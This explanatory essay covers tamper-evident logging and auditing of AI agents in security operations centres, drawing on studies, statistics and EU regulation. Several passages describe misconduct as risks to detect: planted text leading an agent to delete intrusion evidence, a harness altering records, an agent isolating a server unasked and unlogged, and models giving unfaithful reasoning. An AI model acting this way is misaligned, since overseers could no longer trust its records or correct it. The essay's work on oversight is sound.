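An administrator can usually change an ordinary log without leaving a trace. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tools that record agents' activity and found none that used cryptography to make tampering with stored records detectable.

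The standard remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is not feasible in practice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, calculates each entry's fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the entry's number and its contents:

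hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentsₙ)

This chain has three entries. The fingerprints are invented and have four characters, whereas real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:02 Disabled the clerk's account | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01:03 Isolated the clerk's laptop | 7c1e | 4b90 |
| 3 | 14:01:04 Asked to isolate the payroll server | 4b90 | d35a |

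To check the chain, software starts at entry 1 and recalculates every fingerprint. Suppose an administrator changes entry 2 to "Isolated the clerk's laptop on the analyst's order". Its recalculated fingerprint is e218, which doesn't match the stored 4b90, so the check fails. The administrator can store e218 instead, but entry 3 still lists 4b90 as the previous fingerprint, so the check fails there. Correcting entry 3 changes its own fingerprint from d35a to 91f7, and once the administrator stores that too, the check passes.

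To catch this, the SOC has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else beforehand. If an outside auditor received d35a at 14:02, a chain that ends in 91f7 is not the original. This checkpoint would also reveal that someone had deleted entry 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries. Anyone with enough access can still rewrite any entries added since the last checkpoint, so a SOC should probably send one every minute and after every server isolation.

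Who holds the checkpoint matters more than the technology. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts its checkpoints on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes a blockchain, but accepts that a timestamping service or a public log may do a similar job under different trust assumptions. It adds that a log controlled by the operator still requires trust in the operator. Emailing the fingerprint to the auditor would satisfy most SOCs without revealing anything about the incident.

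### Why the agent should not keep its own log

A hash chain can show that nobody changed a record's entries, but the entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with programming agents in *Hearsay*, by modifying one agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the language model and writes the record of the run. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never wrote in another 14. The record's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

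Records can also be incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies in which the model requested several tools at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 had records that looked complete but were missing tool calls, for this or one other reason.

An intruder could also plant text that leads a SOC's agent to delete evidence of the intrusion, so the agent should have no credentials for editing or deleting log entries. It could still add false entries, so separate software should record the commands it sends. The agent can submit its stated reason under its own name.

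Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. Software then checked the ledger and the harness's own record against each other. On one set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, panels of three people without the ledger noticed 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Giving AI readers the ledger barely changed how often they identified the fault in a run, so a SOC should have software make the comparison and show the reviewer only the differences.

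Most SOCs already have other systems that could serve as the ledger. The isolation tool logs the commands it carries out, and the identity system logs disabled accounts. Comparing the isolation tool's log with the agent's record can reveal isolations missing from the agent's record, as well as recorded isolations that failed or never happened. Real systems use different clocks and names for the same laptop, so a SOC should expect more false alarms than Dai and colleagues had in a sandbox.

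### Testing a claim about the agent

Suppose a manager tells the board that an analyst approves every server isolation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it names the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The reviewer and the manager should also agree in advance what the records must show for the claim to hold. The manager's claim might become "Under policy 17, every server isolation in November had an analyst's prior approval that named the server." The isolation tool's log and the approval system's log would settle it.

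A single isolation without an approval disproves the claim that every isolation was approved, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the reviewer needs evidence that no isolation is missing from the records. Zhao's proof uses two possible histories with identical agent logs. In one of them, the agent also isolated a server without asking and didn't log it. A reviewer who reads only the agent's log can't tell the two histories apart, so no sound rule could find the claim supported from that log alone.

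If a storage fault destroyed an hour of approval records, reviewers cannot tell whether the isolations in that hour were approved. Counting them as violations would wrongly assume that approval was never given, but the SOC should treat the loss of the records as a separate failure.

A click in the agent's own window is also poor evidence of approval. In Zhao's invented example, a user confirms in the agent's chat interface and the agent emails a document to the press, but the separate authorisation server never issued permission for that email. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click from somebody's account. The five-minute credential for a single server would be better evidence, because another system issues it and it names the server. Neither record would show whether the analyst understood the request.

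### What a random sample can prove

The board will also want to know how often the agent is wrong. Nobody can review 10,000 actions a day, so reviewers have to check a random sample. If a share p of the agent's actions are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n actions contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%.

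If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 300 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions, the upper limit on its fault rate is about 1%, so it could still be making about 100 faults a day. If the reviewer finds one fault, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 160 faults a day. Lowering the limit to ten faults a day requires a sample of about 3,000 actions with no faults. At five minutes per action, reviewing 300 actions takes 25 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 250.

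These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a fault rate of about 2%. The sample should also come from the logs of the isolation tool and the other systems that carry out the agent's commands, because a sample taken only from the agent's own record can't include actions missing from it.

A simple random sample is a bad way to check rare and serious actions. If 20 of the day's 10,000 actions are server isolations, a random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of including none of them. The SOC should review all 20 and sample the rest. It should also start a new sample after each update to the agent, because good results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

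### Why replay can fail

A reviewer who finds a questionable decision may want to run it again, but sending the agent the same request the next morning may well produce a different result. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that an agent's parts change independently: the supplier may update the model without notice, and somebody may edit the prompt, a tool or the documents the agent consults. The network will have changed too, partly because of the agent itself. The clerk's laptop is now offline and the account disabled, so fresh lookups will return different answers. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random.

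NovaFabric's "mocked" replay uses the model's stored responses instead of calling the model again. In tests it never called a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the system did not also use the tools' stored responses. A SOC should therefore record the answer to every lookup as well as the query.

Replaying stored responses reconstructs the order of events, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with different evidence. Reviewers can test that by rerunning the decision without the payroll contact, as on the review screen, though one rerun isn't enough for a language model. If the agent isolates the laptop in 19 of 20 runs with the contact and in 3 of 20 without it, the contact clearly mattered. Reviewers can't run this test if the supplier has withdrawn the model, which is a good reason to host a containment agent's model locally and keep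 old versions.

A SOC might also want to try a new model on old incidents. This works only until the new model does something the old one didn't. If it looks up a machine that the old model ignored, the record has no result to return, and someone has to simulate the rest.

### The agent's account of its reasons

The isolation tool's log can confirm that the agent isolated the laptop at 14:01:03, but not that it did so because of the payroll contact. If the agent runs on a language model, the evidence for its reason is usually text the model wrote, such as a short explanation or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

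A model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of logically opposite questions. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with plausible reasoning each time, so at least one of the arguments was probably built to fit the answer. Models trained to think at length did better, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

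*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that plant a hint in the question, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. Models in the early experiments followed such hints without mentioning them. A later study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it used one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's working and its final answer can differ. A SOC that stores only the final explanation may therefore lose factors mentioned only in the working.

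Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions and old models, so a SOC can't assume the reported rates apply to its own agent, but it can test the agent. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several probes, one of which inserts a mistake into the model's working. In the clerk's case, the reviewer could insert "the device is the clerk's new phone". If the agent still isolates the laptop, the working probably had little influence on the decision. The reviewer could also test the stated reason by rerunning the decision without the payroll contact. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check for chains of thought.

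The review screen should label every passage with its author, because readers are bad at keeping track of who wrote what. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers asked one of the models only what had happened, it repeated an invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

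The stated reason still belongs in the record, even if it is unfaithful. The analyst at 14:01 relied on it, and a factual mistake in it may help the reviewer find a faulty tool.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

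The European Commission's *Article 14* requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" for overseeing a high-risk system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, reverse the system's output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Logs kept for only six months would not have covered the whole of the intrusion that went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

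The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

These requirements will probably not apply to most cyber defence tools. Infrastructure systems are high-risk if they are "safety components", and a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance lists AI that monitors a power grid's communication networks and alerts staff to intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page shows that the Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army's version of the Tulpa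 console would be exempt.

A containment agent in a power station is harder to classify. The Commission's example of an exempt tool only raises alerts and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that can disconnect a control computer could put people in danger, and the Omnibus added a rule that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The recital and the new rule support opposite classifications, so the station's owner shouldn't assume that a "cybersecurity" label exempts the agent. A tool outside the infrastructure category may also be high-risk on other grounds, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

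An exempt SOC could still use Article 14 as a checklist, though it would have to decide what a "safe state" is, since whatever the agent has isolated stays isolated after the agent is stopped. The SOC would also need evidence that oversight happens. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, asks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route, and dismisses the organisational chart that many teams offer.

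### Reporting an incident under NIS2

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) is more likely to affect a SOC, because its reporting duties depend on the incident and not on whether AI was involved. An incident is reportable if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The directive's text, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), sets three main deadlines:

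| Deadline | Report | What the agent's record can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Early warning: is the cause suspected to be malicious, and could other countries be affected? | The unknown device and the misused password |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Initial assessment of severity and impact, with any technical signs of the intrusion | Machines isolated, addresses contacted |
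| One month after the 72-hour report | Final report | The full timeline, including what people restored |

If the incident is still going on after that month, the organisation sends a progress report, then sends the final report within a month of finishing its handling of the incident, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The final report also covers the measures taken to limit the damage, which are hard to describe if the agent did not record all of its actions.

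An agent's mistake may also be reportable. The early warning must indicate whether the cause is suspected to be malicious, which implies that accidents count too. A hospital may therefore have to report severe disruption caused by its own agent wrongly isolating the booking server.

It is less clear when an organisation "becomes aware" if its agent detects the intruder at 14:01 and no analyst opens the alert until 14:55. The record should contain both times. Counting from 14:01 is safer. The SOC loses only 54 minutes by doing so here, but it could lose a whole night if nobody is on shift.

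Under *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, governments should ensure that reporting doesn't take staff away from handling the incident. Software could help by drafting reports from the log for a person to check. The rules may also become simpler. In October 2026 the EU's member states backed a single national entry point for cyber and data reports and a 96-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). This is only a negotiating position, and talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports.

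### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is probably the smallest cost of keeping these records. If each action's record takes up 200 kilobytes, 10,000 actions a day produce 2 gigabytes, and 400 days of records fit on one ordinary disk. Raw network traffic would take up far more space, so a SOC might store only the parts that the agent read.

Delay is a bigger concern at machine speed. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric lost no records, but its central collector never handled more than about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. An agent that waited that long for confirmation would give an intruder time to reach a second computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event by sending checkpoints later. A SOC's system could write a local entry before each action and send the checkpoint afterwards. If the local log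 fails, the agent could keep isolating laptops but ask before acting on a server.

The record will also contain things the SOC would rather not keep, such as the clerk's emails or a password typed into the wrong box. In a small test, after repairs to its rules, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. A real network will have credentials in formats that the test did not include.

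*aiAuthZ* lets the SOC delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. It calculates fingerprints from digests of the contents and from the decisions, and stores the full contents separately in encrypted form. The SOC can erase the clerk's details and still prove that the agent isolated the laptop at 14:01:03, but it can no longer replay the decision. A reasonable compromise might be to erase the contents of routine blocks after six months and keep those of isolations for two years, if data protection law allows it.

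The record also affects analysts, because it covers their actions as well as the agent's. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) propose in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* that systems for directing drones collect operators' instructions, workload and response times, possibly with eye-trackers. In the clerk's incident, an eye-tracker might show whether the analyst read the warning about the payroll server. But few analysts would want to work under one, and the SOC would have to store the recordings for as long as the rest of the evidence.
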